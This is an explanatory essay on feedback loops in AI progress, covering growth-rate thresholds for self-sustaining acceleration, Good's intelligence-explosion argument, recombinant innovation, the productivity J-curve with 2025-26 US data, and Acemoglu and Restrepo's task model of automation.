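# Self-reinforcing dynamics in AI progress: how research, investment, automation and reliance feed one another

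## What a self-reinforcing process is and when it accelerates

A self-reinforcing process is one whose results strengthen the causes that produced them. Compound interest is a familiar example. A deposit earns interest, the interest is added to the deposit, and the larger deposit earns more the following year. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) involves several such processes. Engineers at AI companies use existing systems to write the software for the next ones. Customers pay for AI services, the companies spend the money on chips, and more chips make the services better. A firm that sees its rivals adopt AI may feel it has to follow.

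Much older technologies also reinforced themselves (machine tools make machine tools), so whether growth accelerates depends far more on the strength of such a process than on its presence. A weak process adds to growth that other causes already drive, while a strong enough one makes growth speed up by itself, even if nobody hires another researcher or buys another chip. Economists and philosophers have worked out how strong the process must be for this to happen, and the threshold is sharper than everyday talk of "snowballing" suggests.

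### Loops and their strength

A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which a system's output later becomes one of its inputs. For example, when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the amplifier makes the sound louder and the microphone picks it up again. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the volume rises in steps. If the microphone and loudspeaker are thirty metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel between them. This loop is reinforcing, meaning it amplifies any change that enters it. A balancing loop dampens change, as when a room warms up and its thermostat cuts the heating so that the room cools again.

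Real systems usually contain both kinds. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives an example in its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May, which speeds up work on later versions of Claude. The amount of new code has also made human review a bottleneck, a scarce input that limits output however abundant the other inputs become.

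Economists use elasticities to measure how strong a loop is. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If 1 per cent more buses on a city route bring 0.5 per cent more passengers, the elasticity of passengers with respect to buses is 0.5. If the bus company also spends its fares on the service, so that 1 per cent more passengers pay for 0.8 per cent more buses, the two effects form a loop. The loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

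If the city pays for 1 per cent more buses, the extra passengers pay for a further 0.4 per cent, the passengers on those buses pay for another 0.16 per cent, and so on, to a total of about 1.67 per cent. The loop is reinforcing, but the additions shrink towards zero after adding two thirds to the effect of the city's money. At a strength of 0.9 instead of 0.4, the same initial increase would lead to a total rise of about 10 per cent. At a strength of one or more, the additions would never shrink towards zero.

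*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this threshold with an example from physics. Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that split a uranium atom released more neutrons, which could split more atoms. The average number of neutrons that one neutron produced in the next round is called k. The team raised k by drawing out a neutron-absorbing rod six inches at a time, and each time the neutron count rose and then levelled off. After a final pull of twelve inches, k was 1.0006, and the count kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down twenty-eight minutes later.

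The doubling took as long as two minutes largely because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, which slowed the whole reaction. Had k reached 1.0006 without these late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The strength of a loop thus determines whether growth can sustain itself, while the time needed for one trip round the loop strongly affects how fast that growth is. Fermi's reaction did not accelerate in the sense that matters for AI, because its doubling time stayed constant.

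### Three regimes of growth

Knowledge differs from buses in one respect. Existing knowledge affects the speed at which new knowledge arrives, so a weak loop does not bring knowledge to a standstill; it lets growth go on at a falling percentage rate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones that captures this. In its barest form it reads

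dA/dt = A^φ

Here A is the level of a technology and dA/dt is how much it improves per unit of time. The exponent φ is an elasticity, which means that if A is 1 per cent higher, the technology improves φ per cent faster. Outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers, stay constant. If A affects its own improvement through several loops, φ is the sum of their strengths.

Each doubling of A covers twice the distance of the doubling before it, at 2^φ times the speed. It therefore takes 2^(1−φ) times as long. If the first doubling takes one year, the consequences are these:

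| φ | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | All later doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 22.6 years | 75 years | ever slower |
| 1 | equally long | 1 year | 10 years | one a year, without end |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | all complete by year 7.7 |

With φ = 0.5, the loop is reinforcing. At four times the starting level, the technology improves twice as fast in absolute terms, but its percentage growth rate has halved and keeps falling. A reinforcing loop can therefore speed up absolute progress for decades even as percentage growth slows.

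With φ = 1, growth is exponential, meaning that the growth rate is constant. Acceleration here means a rising growth rate, so exponential growth doesn't qualify, although people often call it "accelerating" because each year's addition is larger than the last. An exponential trend doesn't show that φ equals one, because a research field with φ = 0.5 can also hold its growth rate steady by expanding its research effort by 41 per cent with every doubling. Something like this seems to have happened in much of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors that put the elasticity well below one, so steady progress in them has needed ever more research.

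Growth speeds up while all outside inputs stay constant only if φ is above one. This is called self-sustaining acceleration. In the bottom row of the table, it leads to an infinite level within eight years. That result depends on φ staying the same forever, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would.

Acceleration can fade when AI speeds up only part of a job. Suppose a training program has two steps that each use half of the total computing time. If AI can speed up only one of them, even making that step infinitely fast only doubles the program's speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a "growth spurt", in which φ exceeds one for a while, then drops as the step that AI cannot help with takes up most of the remaining time.

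Ord adds that growth can accelerate for ever without reaching infinity in finite time. If the monthly growth rate of some ability went from 10 per cent to 20, then 30, and so on, the ability would eventually outgrow any exponential but still be finite in every month. Ord also models the loop as a series of separate steps, since a new AI system takes time to design and train. In that model, however large the improvement per step, growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the steps shrink towards zero duration fast enough. If steps have a minimum duration and each brings the same percentage gain, growth settles into a very rapid exponential.

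A measured φ above one is therefore evidence of acceleration over the stretch of progress measured, but much weaker evidence about where the process ends.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

The idea that AI might cross the threshold is older than most of this mathematics. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He also thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

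The word "unquestionably" depends on a premise that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without it the argument fails. Suppose, as in Chalmers's illustration, that the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent, that successor manages a gain of only 5 per cent, the next one 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but the endless series adds up to a gain of only about 21 per cent.

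This happens because of what economists call diminishing returns to research, where each further improvement takes more effort than the last. Yudkowsky is more sympathetic to Good's conclusion, but agrees that it depends on the returns from using intelligence to produce more intelligence. He treats the size of those returns as an open problem.

Some evidence counts against proportionality. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad reports that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 to 114 billion between 1972 and 2022, a factor of about 33 million. Performance in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction rose only linearly while hardware grew exponentially.

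That comparison is weaker than it looks, because whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Ord notes that chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating a given opponent, so progress that is linear in ratings is exponential in odds. Chalmers concedes that Good's argument also depends on the scale, since for any measure of intelligence on which it works, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it does not. A defender of Good can also make the more modest claim that proportionality only has to hold long enough, perhaps for a hundred steps, to carry machines far beyond human ability. Whether it does depends on the size of φ over that range, which no argument from definitions can settle.

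### Four notions under one name

Writers on AI now use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for Good's scenario and for much weaker ones. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares about thirty texts that use it to make quite different claims. In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists who wrote the September paper classify current uses. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the entrepreneur Elon Musk apply the phrase to any feedback from AI abilities to AI improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. Anthropic's report uses it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously.

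Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase as a technical term and distinguish four notions. The weakest is a feedback loop, which AI and most other technologies have had for a long time. A stronger one is automatable research, meaning that AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. People might still do the research for years after AI reaches that ability, because of regulation or slow adoption. The third is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. The fourth is an intelligence explosion, which strictly means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time, though many writers use the term loosely for any very rapid AI-driven progress.

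Full automation of research and accelerating progress can each occur without the other. Progress could still fade after AI took over every research task, if ideas became harder to find faster than the automated researchers improved. Acceleration could also begin while people still do part of the work, since the definition only requires that their number stay constant. In its report, Anthropic describes a middle outcome in which humans keep choosing research directions while efficiency gains compound, and considers it the likely near-term path. On the evidence available in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that AI is below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, with its feedback loops growing stronger.

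Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects progress to become literally infinite. The formula may describe a long period of rapid progress well and then fail near some physical or practical limit. Infinity can also result from the choice of measure. For example, a system's average time between mistakes goes to infinity when its reliability on the tasks in question reaches 100 per cent.

### Three hard cases

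Chip design is a useful test of these definitions. Engineers have long used computers to design processors, so the feedback loop clearly exists, but the measured elasticity for semiconductors is well below one. In a 1985 model that Ord retells, the early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described what could change if AI did the designing. Each doubling of chip speed requires the same amount of work, which at first takes AI researchers two years. These researchers run on the latest chips, so after the first doubling they think twice as fast and need one year for the next, then half a year, then a quarter. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, which corresponds to φ = 2.

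The result depends heavily on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each one took twice as much thought as the last, the researchers' added speed would only offset the added difficulty, and every doubling would take two years. If each took three times as much, successive doublings would take two years, three years, then four and a half. The same loop can therefore slow down, hold steady or accelerate, depending on how quickly the problems get harder. A factory also needs a minimum time to produce a new generation of chips. With a floor of three months, even Solomonoff's original process would level out at four doublings a year.

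A one-off speed-up can be mistaken for self-sustaining acceleration, in which each improvement raises the growth rate again. Ord imagines that AI makes research ten times faster and then changes nothing further. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the old rate, which could be dangerous enough, but exponential growth would only have become steeper exponential growth. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay sceptical of the idea, reports a recent METR estimate that Anthropic's scores on standard tests rose in one year by as much as would earlier have taken two, mostly because of AI assistance. That large change of pace fits a one-off speed-up as well as it fits the start of self-sustaining acceleration. The two may be hard to tell apart for some time, since a one-off speed-up spread over several years also shows a rising growth rate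 until it ends.

Two trends can rise together without forming a loop. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, by the company's own count, and its models improved greatly over the same period. Training compute, the computing power used to make a model, has grown four- to fivefold a year across the industry since 2010. More training compute gives better models, and better models write more code, so both trends would rise even if the extra code did nothing to improve the next model. A loop needs a causal link in each direction, and an elasticity is defined as the effect of one input with the others held fixed. The cleanest evidence would therefore come from varying how much AI help researchers get while keeping their computing power constant. Cunningham and colleagues include randomised trials of researchers' productivity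 among the data they would like to see.

### The loops in AI progress

Four loops affect the growth of AI. In the research loop, better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. In the adoption loop, people's use of AI lowers its cost, improves it or puts pressure on others to use it, which leads to more use. In the investment loop, use of AI brings in revenue and funding, which pay for computing power that improves AI and widens its use. In the reliance loop, people and organisations change their skills, staff or systems around AI until stopping would leave them worse off than if they had never started, and continued use makes them more dependent.

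## Brynjolfsson and McAfee on innovations that make further innovation easier

The research loop is a special case of an older claim, that inventions in general make later inventions easier. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the management scholar Andrew McAfee, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made an influential case for it in *Race Against the Machine* (2011) and *The Second Machine Age* (2014). They wrote the first book after a deep recession, when US median income had stopped growing robustly and some economists blamed a shortage of powerful new ideas. In their summary of the book, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012) argued instead that innovation had sped up so much that it was leaving many workers behind.

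Brynjolfsson and McAfee start from three premises: computing power grows exponentially, information is becoming digital and therefore almost free to copy, and innovations often recombine earlier ones. In their account, innovation reinforces itself because new ideas make computing cheaper and connect more people, who then have more material for the next ideas.

### Steady doubling and the chessboard

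The first premise rests on Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that the number of transistors on the cheapest type of chip was doubling every year. Later versions of the law put the doubling time at 18 months. Brynjolfsson and McAfee illustrate the effect of steady doubling with an old story borrowed from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The inventor of chess asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The first 32 squares hold about 4.3 billion grains, roughly the yield of one large field. The 33rd square alone holds about the same number, and the whole board holds about 18 quintillion, a pile bigger than Mount Everest.

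In a passage from the book reprinted in WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* (2012), Brynjolfsson and McAfee date the middle of the chessboard to 2006. They count 32 doublings of 18 months each from 1958, when US government statisticians first listed information technology as a category of business investment. They interpret the surprises of the years after 2006 as early products of the "second half of the chessboard". Their main example is driving. In a 2004 race for driverless vehicles over a 150-mile desert course, the best entrant covered less than eight miles. Six years later, Google announced that its modified cars had driven more than 140,000 miles on American roads with only minor human input.

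The rice doubles from square to square on both halves of the board, so it grows exponentially at a constant rate, and the second half involves no threshold. The date also depends on the assumed doubling time, since 24 months would put the middle of the board in 2022 and 12 months in 1990. The story does explain why steady progress can surprise people: a few more doublings can take a machine from far below human performance to far above it.

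Better algorithms also contributed to the improvement. The computer scientist Martin Grötschel found that computers could solve a standard optimisation problem about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors contributed a factor of 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of 43,000. This is a single type of problem, but it supports Brynjolfsson and McAfee's view that ideas can multiply the value of a given machine.

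### Building blocks that never wear out

The second premise is that using digital information doesn't use it up, and copying it costs almost nothing. InfoQ's *Book Review* of *The Second Machine Age* recounts Brynjolfsson and McAfee's example of Waze, a navigation app that combines digital street maps, the positions of users' cars and their reports of traffic jams. Once this information is digital, other products can use it too.

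The third premise is that existing innovations can be recombined into new ones. The World Wide Web combined an existing data network, a markup language for laying out pages and a simple program for viewing them, none of which was especially new. The Web then became an ingredient in search engines and later in mobile applications. Brynjolfsson and McAfee contrast this with mining and farming, where use depletes the resource, and conclude that the world is "in no danger of running out of new combinations to try".

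Computers matter more in this argument than most inventions because they are a general purpose technology, meaning one that changes much of the economy, as steam power and electricity did. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg say that such technologies are used in many industries, keep improving, and make research in those industries more productive as they improve. An advance in computing can therefore help a drug company or a car maker invent something, and a few of those inventions may in turn improve computing.

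In his slides for a talk, *Prospects for Growth in the Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson (2015) wrote that every invention makes it easier to invent something else. He also saw people as part of this loop, since someone who joins the global network gains access to the world's knowledge and can add to it.

### Counting the combinations

Such a loop could be strong if each new idea combines two existing ones, because doubling the number of ideas would then roughly quadruple the number of possible pairs. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, 20 can form 190, and 40 can form 780. In general, n ideas can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of economic growth on this kind of process, which he compared to an agricultural station breeding new plants by crossing old varieties.

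Most pairs are useless. The economist George Akerlof, Charles Jones recalls in *Growth and Ideas*, is said to have asked how many of them were "like chicken ice cream". But a small and constant share of successes is enough for explosive growth. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation, works through a case that starts with 100 ideas. Researchers test every untried pair in each round, and 1 per cent of the pairs succeed and join the stock. Carried forward, the example gives these approximate figures:

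| Round | Ideas at the start | Untried pairs | Growth in the stock of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 49% |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 40% |
| 2 | 210 | 11,000 | 51% |
| 3 | 320 | 28,000 | 89% |
| 4 | 600 | 130,000 | 210% |
| 5 | 1,900 | 1.6 million | 840% |
| 6 | 17,600 | 153 million | more than 8,000% |

For several rounds the process looks like ordinary exponential growth, and then it explodes. If the number of new ideas rises with the square of the number of existing ones, φ is about 2, far above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Weitzman noted in passing that a long period of slow growth followed by an explosion resembles the history of innovation. Yet income per person has grown steadily for the past hundred years, so something must have held the explosion back.

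Weitzman answers that testing ideas takes resources. Suppose each test costs $1 million. The US economy produced about $21 trillion in 2020, so it could pay for at most 21 million tests a year. Round 5 would cost less than a tenth of that output, but round 6 would cost about seven times all of it. From then on, progress depends on how much research the economy can afford rather than on the number of possible ideas. If a constant share of output goes into research and a constant share of tests succeeds, growth becomes exponential.

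Weitzman's model weakens the inference that Brynjolfsson and McAfee draw from the abundance of possible combinations of ideas. They are right that the world will not run out of combinations, but in the model growth is limited by the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones. A larger stock of untested ideas does not raise that capacity, so once combinations are abundant, adding more no longer speeds up growth.

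### Links without measurements

The two books document the trend in computing power much better than the loop. The loop works only if cheaper computing brings more people and information into invention, these produce more useful combinations, and the resulting inventions make the next round of innovation easier. Brynjolfsson and McAfee support these steps with examples such as the Web and Waze. They do not estimate how many more inventions follow from a 1 per cent increase in building blocks or connected people, so they give no measure of the loop's strength.

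Later research has filled only part of this gap. In a 2025 paper, the economist Songyuan Teng describes empirical evidence on recombination as scarce, but finds that recombination plays a substantial and growing role in pharmaceuticals. This supports the premise that new ideas often come from old ones. It does not establish that a larger stock of old ideas makes each new one easier to produce, and the best-known evidence on that question is unfavourable.

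### Are the best ideas already taken?

The economist Robert Gordon disputes the premise that inventions are becoming more valuable. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the inventions of the century after 1870, including electric light, the car and indoor plumbing, transformed daily life in ways that can't be repeated. Cities, for example, could replace horses with engines only once. In an earlier paper, he asked readers to choose between giving up everything invented since 2002 and giving up running water and indoor toilets. He expected almost everyone to keep the plumbing.

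Gordon's thought experiment compares the total value of two sets of inventions, not the rate at which new ones arrive. Brynjolfsson's slides quote a forecast similar to Gordon's by Alvin Hansen, a prominent American economist who told his colleagues in 1938 that the great era of growth was over. Decades of rapid growth followed. Hansen's mistake doesn't make Gordon wrong, but it shows how hard it is to judge future inventions from a list of past ones.

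Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb raise a more damaging objection in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They treat economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, or growth per researcher. The newsletter Not Boring, in *What Do You Do With an Idea?*, describes how they applied this to Moore's law, crop yields, medical innovation and the economy as a whole. Research productivity fell in every case. Doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

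This finding undermines Brynjolfsson and McAfee's best example of a self-improving process, Moore's law. Companies kept it on pace by hiring more researchers, because self-improvement alone was not enough. Chip density doubled about twenty times over the period, so each doubling took roughly 15 per cent more researchers than the one before. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling would have taken about 15 per cent longer than the one before, which corresponds to φ of about 0.8.

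A defender of recombination can accept falling research productivity and still expect steady growth. In a 2021 model that the psychohistory essay explains, Jones assumes that combinations differ in quality and that researchers benefit only from those that beat the current best. Suppose quality follows a bell curve centred on zero. If the best known method scores 0, half of new combinations are better. If it scores 1, about one in six is better, and if it scores 5, fewer than one in three million are. Improvements get explosively harder to find, but the number of possible combinations also grows explosively. Under a range of common assumptions, the two effects cancel out and growth is exponential at a constant rate.

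Jones's result holds only if people can sort through the possibilities without using resources and spend research money only on the promising ones. If every trial used resources, progress in this model would slow. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described something like this sorting when he wrote that useless combinations never even came to his mind, but few research laboratories would describe their work that way.

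### Whether AI can relax the limit

If innovation is limited by how fast people can sort and test ideas, AI might ease that limit. *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), models AI that predicts which combinations are most likely to work, in fields such as genomics, drug discovery and materials science. Better prediction could speed up discovery and, with it, economic growth. In the example with 100 ideas, software that picked pairs with a 2 per cent chance of success instead of 1 per cent would double the number of new ideas for the same research budget.

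Agrawal and colleagues doubt that this can go on forever, because the number of combinations grows too large for any searcher. If an invention can use any number of ingredients instead of two, 266 ideas allow about 10^80 combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the US patent office sorts technologies into more than 150,000 detailed classes. The difficulty is somewhat smaller than the number of combinations suggests, since a good search method skips most of them, just as a chess program ignores most of the games that could follow from a position. AI can also help researchers find existing knowledge that they would otherwise miss, and in the model that benefit lasts even after exhaustive search has become hopeless.

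Doubling the success rate once brings only a one-off speed-up, unless each round of discoveries also improves the AI that selects the next round. Testing also has to get cheaper. An AI system that names the ten most promising drug candidates still leaves someone to run the trials, so the bottleneck may simply move from choosing ideas to checking them. Weitzman's own model allows for growth that stops, stays steady or goes to infinity, depending on whether ideas become harder or easier to combine as they accumulate. AI makes the last case easier to imagine, but how hard ideas are to combine remains a matter for measurement. (The same arithmetic applied to AI research itself is a subject of its own.)

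### The productivity J-curve

Output per hour of work grew unusually slowly in the United States between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019, although it should have grown faster if computing had accelerated innovation. Brynjolfsson has since developed an explanation in which a powerful technology can at first make productivity look worse because of the reorganisation it requires. In his 2015 slides, he put computer equipment at 10 per cent of the total assets involved in computerisation, related technology at 15 per cent, and organisational changes such as new procedures at 75 per cent.

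National statistics largely fail to count this spending as investment. Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces 100 units of output. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, so output drops to 90 units and measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. The ten employees are building something of lasting value, but the statistics don't count it as output. When they finish, they return to production and the firm makes 115 units. Measured productivity then rises by 28 per cent, from 90 units to 115, although the real improvement over the original 100 is 15 per cent. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs in a J shape.

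Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, formalised this and applied it to US data on total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. After they added the missing investments related to computer hardware and software, productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official figure. In a 2018 version of the paper, they put the gap at 11.3 per cent for the end of 2004. Official statistics would therefore have understated annual growth between those dates by about 0.3 percentage points. This correction is modest and came mostly from software. For AI, they found effects that were "small but growing".

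The J-curve is also hard to refute with productivity statistics alone, because weak growth can mean that firms are still investing and strong growth can mean that they have begun to benefit. An independent measure of how much firms spend on reorganisation would make the theory much easier to test.

### US productivity in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the upward part of the curve had begun, and estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025. The official figure was lower, at 2.1 per cent, according to a government release reprinted in the trade paper Used Car News as *Productivity Increased in Q4*. Growth from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 was 2.5 per cent.

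The official numbers for 2026 are also good without being extraordinary. For the year to the third quarter, the first estimate appeared in November in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. On 8 December the agency raised it to 2.4 per cent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The table compares the growth of output per hour outside farming over several periods:

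| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Since early 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5% |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity growth has recovered from its weak spell, as the J-curve would predict, but only to about its average since 1947, and the last three readings in the table show no upward trend. The higher average since 2019 also covers the disruption of the pandemic and three years before ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, so AI cannot explain all of it.

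Productivity growth looks more dramatic in single quarters. It reached an annualised rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, but was only 1.4 per cent in the quarter before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate in August. After a similar jump a year earlier, The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* connected rising productivity with heavy business investment in AI. Heavy investment at the same time is weak evidence that AI had already made workers more productive. Quarterly figures can also be revised substantially. In March 2026 the Bureau raised its productivity figures for much of 2024 and 2025 because people had worked fewer hours than it first thought, though it did not change its estimates of output.

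Differences between sectors are more compatible with an effect of AI. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 5.0 per cent in non-financial corporations and fell by 0.1 per cent in manufacturing. AI could have caused this gap by helping office work before it helped factories, but so could many other factors. If firms are now benefiting from earlier reorganisation, the J-curve implies that official statistics currently overstate the underlying improvement.

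### Bounty and spread

Productivity statistics also leave out benefits that people do not pay for. *The Second Machine Age* calls the gains from digital technology "bounty" and the growing inequality that comes with them "spread". InfoQ's reviewer complained that the authors criticise standard measures such as gross domestic product (GDP) but offer no clear alternative for measuring the bounty.

In *The Wall Street Journal* in August 2025, Brynjolfsson and the economist Avinash Collis estimated how much consumers benefit from chatbots and similar tools. They asked Americans how much money they would need to receive to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98. Multiplied by about 82 million users and twelve months, this comes to roughly $97 billion of value for consumers in 2024, equal to about a third of 1 per cent of GDP. The answers are rough, since few people have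 had to put a price on going without a chatbot. The estimate also measures how much people benefit, not how much they contribute to further progress. A student benefits from free homework help, but that help contributes to progress in AI only if it leads to new ideas, or to revenue or data that developers can use.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to find a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. If young programmers and analysts cannot get their first jobs, fewer people may later have the experience to judge which new combinations are worth pursuing. That would work against the loop Brynjolfsson and McAfee described, in which connecting more people produces more ideas, unless AI also takes over the judging.

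## Acemoglu and Restrepo on how automation encourages and discourages more automation

When AI takes over entry-level work, the displaced workers compete for other jobs and wages tend to fall. Lower wages then give firms less reason to automate the next job. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built a model of economic growth around this response. Their model describes mainly a balancing loop, although other writers often cite them for a spiral in which automation leads to more automation. The model also has reinforcing parts, which can outweigh the balancing loop if machines become cheap enough.

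Acemoglu and Restrepo's model is meant to explain why demand for labour grew and labour's share of national income stayed broadly stable over the last 200 years, despite many waves of automation. They describe this puzzle in a 2018 research brief for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

### The task model

*The race between machines and humans* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016) allows better technology to lower wages, which many older growth models rule out. It does so by describing production as a set of tasks. A restaurant, for example, has to take orders, cook, wash up and keep accounts. The firm gives each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation means that machines become able to do a task that only people could do before.

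In a hypothetical economy with 100 tasks and a fixed number of workers, buyers always spend 1 per cent of their money on each task. Machines do 30 tasks, so their owners earn 30 per cent of all income and labour earns 70 per cent. If machines take over ten more tasks, labour's share drops to 60 per cent, which is called the displacement effect.

Automation also has a productivity effect. Because machines do the ten tasks more cheaply, total output grows, and workers earn more from the 60 tasks they still do. If output was 100 at the start, labour earned 70. It now earns 60 per cent of the new output, so wages rise only if output grows by more than 16.7 per cent.

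Suppose that machines can do the ten newly automated tasks at half the cost of labour, and that nobody has yet built more machines, so the existing ones have to cover 40 tasks instead of 30. Output then rises by only about 5 per cent, and wages fall by about 10 per cent. For wages to rise straight away, machines would have to do the work at less than about a sixth of labour's cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" technologies for those that replace workers without raising output much, and these can hurt workers more than excellent technologies do.

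### More machines and better machines

The wage loss need not last. In the example, each machine now earns its owner about 40 per cent more than before, because machines are in demand for more tasks. This attracts investment. If firms keep building machines until the return falls back to its old level, the stock of machines grows by about 75 per cent and wages end up above where they started:

| Stage | Output | Labour's share | Wages | Cost of machines relative to labour, same kind of task |
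|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 70% | 100 | 50% |
| Ten more tasks automated, same number of machines | 105 | 60% | 90 | 78% |
| After firms build more machines | 131 | 60% | 112 | 45% |

Labour's share is still 60 per cent in the last row, although wages are 12 per cent higher than at the start. Wages can therefore rise while labour's share of income falls, which matters for reading the statistics of 2026.

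Machines can also get better at tasks they already do, which economists call the deepening of automation. If machines become 10 per cent more productive in all 40 of their tasks, output rises by about 4 per cent. No worker loses a task and labour still gets 60 per cent of output, so wages also rise by about 4 per cent. An example is a faster computer in a payroll department that stopped using paper decades ago.

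### New tasks

If automation were the only kind of technological change, labour's share would keep shrinking. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain the historical puzzle by arguing that technology also creates tasks for people. Railways replaced stagecoaches, but they needed engineers, repairers and conductors, and managers and financiers to run companies of unprecedented size. In the example, if ten new human tasks replace ten obsolete machine tasks, labour's share rises from 60 back to 70 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo later named this the reinstatement effect.

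The economist Wassily Leontief predicted in 1952 that machines would replace workers much as engines had replaced horses. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that people have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks, which horses lacked. Having a comparative advantage in a task means being better at it, relative to other tasks, than a competitor is. People may keep this advantage in some tasks even when machines are better at everything, as long as machines are too scarce to do everything.

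As evidence, they used data on new job titles in the US census. In 2000, about 70 per cent of software developers had new titles. Occupations whose share of new titles was 10 percentage points higher at the start of a decade grew about 5 per cent faster over the next ten years. They estimate that this extra growth accounted for about half of the 17.5 per cent rise in US employment from 1980 to 2007. The data show that new kinds of work were too common to ignore when studying automation, but their link with employment growth is a correlation. Growth could partly be causing the new titles, because an occupation that is already expanding tends to split into specialities with new names.

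### Why automation tends to check itself

In the full version of the model, published in *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018), profit connects automation and the creation of new tasks, so whether they keep pace isn't just luck. Firms invest in machines and direct research towards either automating old tasks or creating new ones, depending on which is more profitable.

In the central result, the economy ends up automating all tasks if the long-run cost of using capital is low enough relative to wages. Otherwise, it has a stable path of balanced growth on which automation and new tasks advance together. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute this stability to the fact that automation "reduces the cost of producing using labor", which discourages further automation and encourages the creation of new tasks. If automation outpaces the creation of new tasks for a while, the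 economy can therefore return to balanced growth.

The second row of the table shows the first step. Before the change, machines did the ten tasks at 50 per cent of labour's cost. Afterwards, they would do the same kind of task at 78 per cent, because wages have fallen and machines are in short supply. For a harder task, the cost of using machines has risen from 70 to 109 per cent of labour's, so automating it would lose money. Designing new tasks for workers has become more attractive because their labour is cheaper.

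Investment later removes part of this brake. In the last row, machines are plentiful again and wages have risen, so machines would be even more competitive in tasks of the same kind than they were at the start. Automation can still be held back because machines take over the tasks that suit them best, leaving those at which people are relatively better. In the example, where wages end up 12 per cent higher, the incentive to automate weakens only if people's advantage over machines is at least 12 per cent greater in the next tasks than in those just automated. This seems a safe assumption with industrial robots, since a machine that welds car bodies is of little use for negotiating a contract. It is less safe with AI, because a general model that learns one kind of office work may be almost as good at the next.

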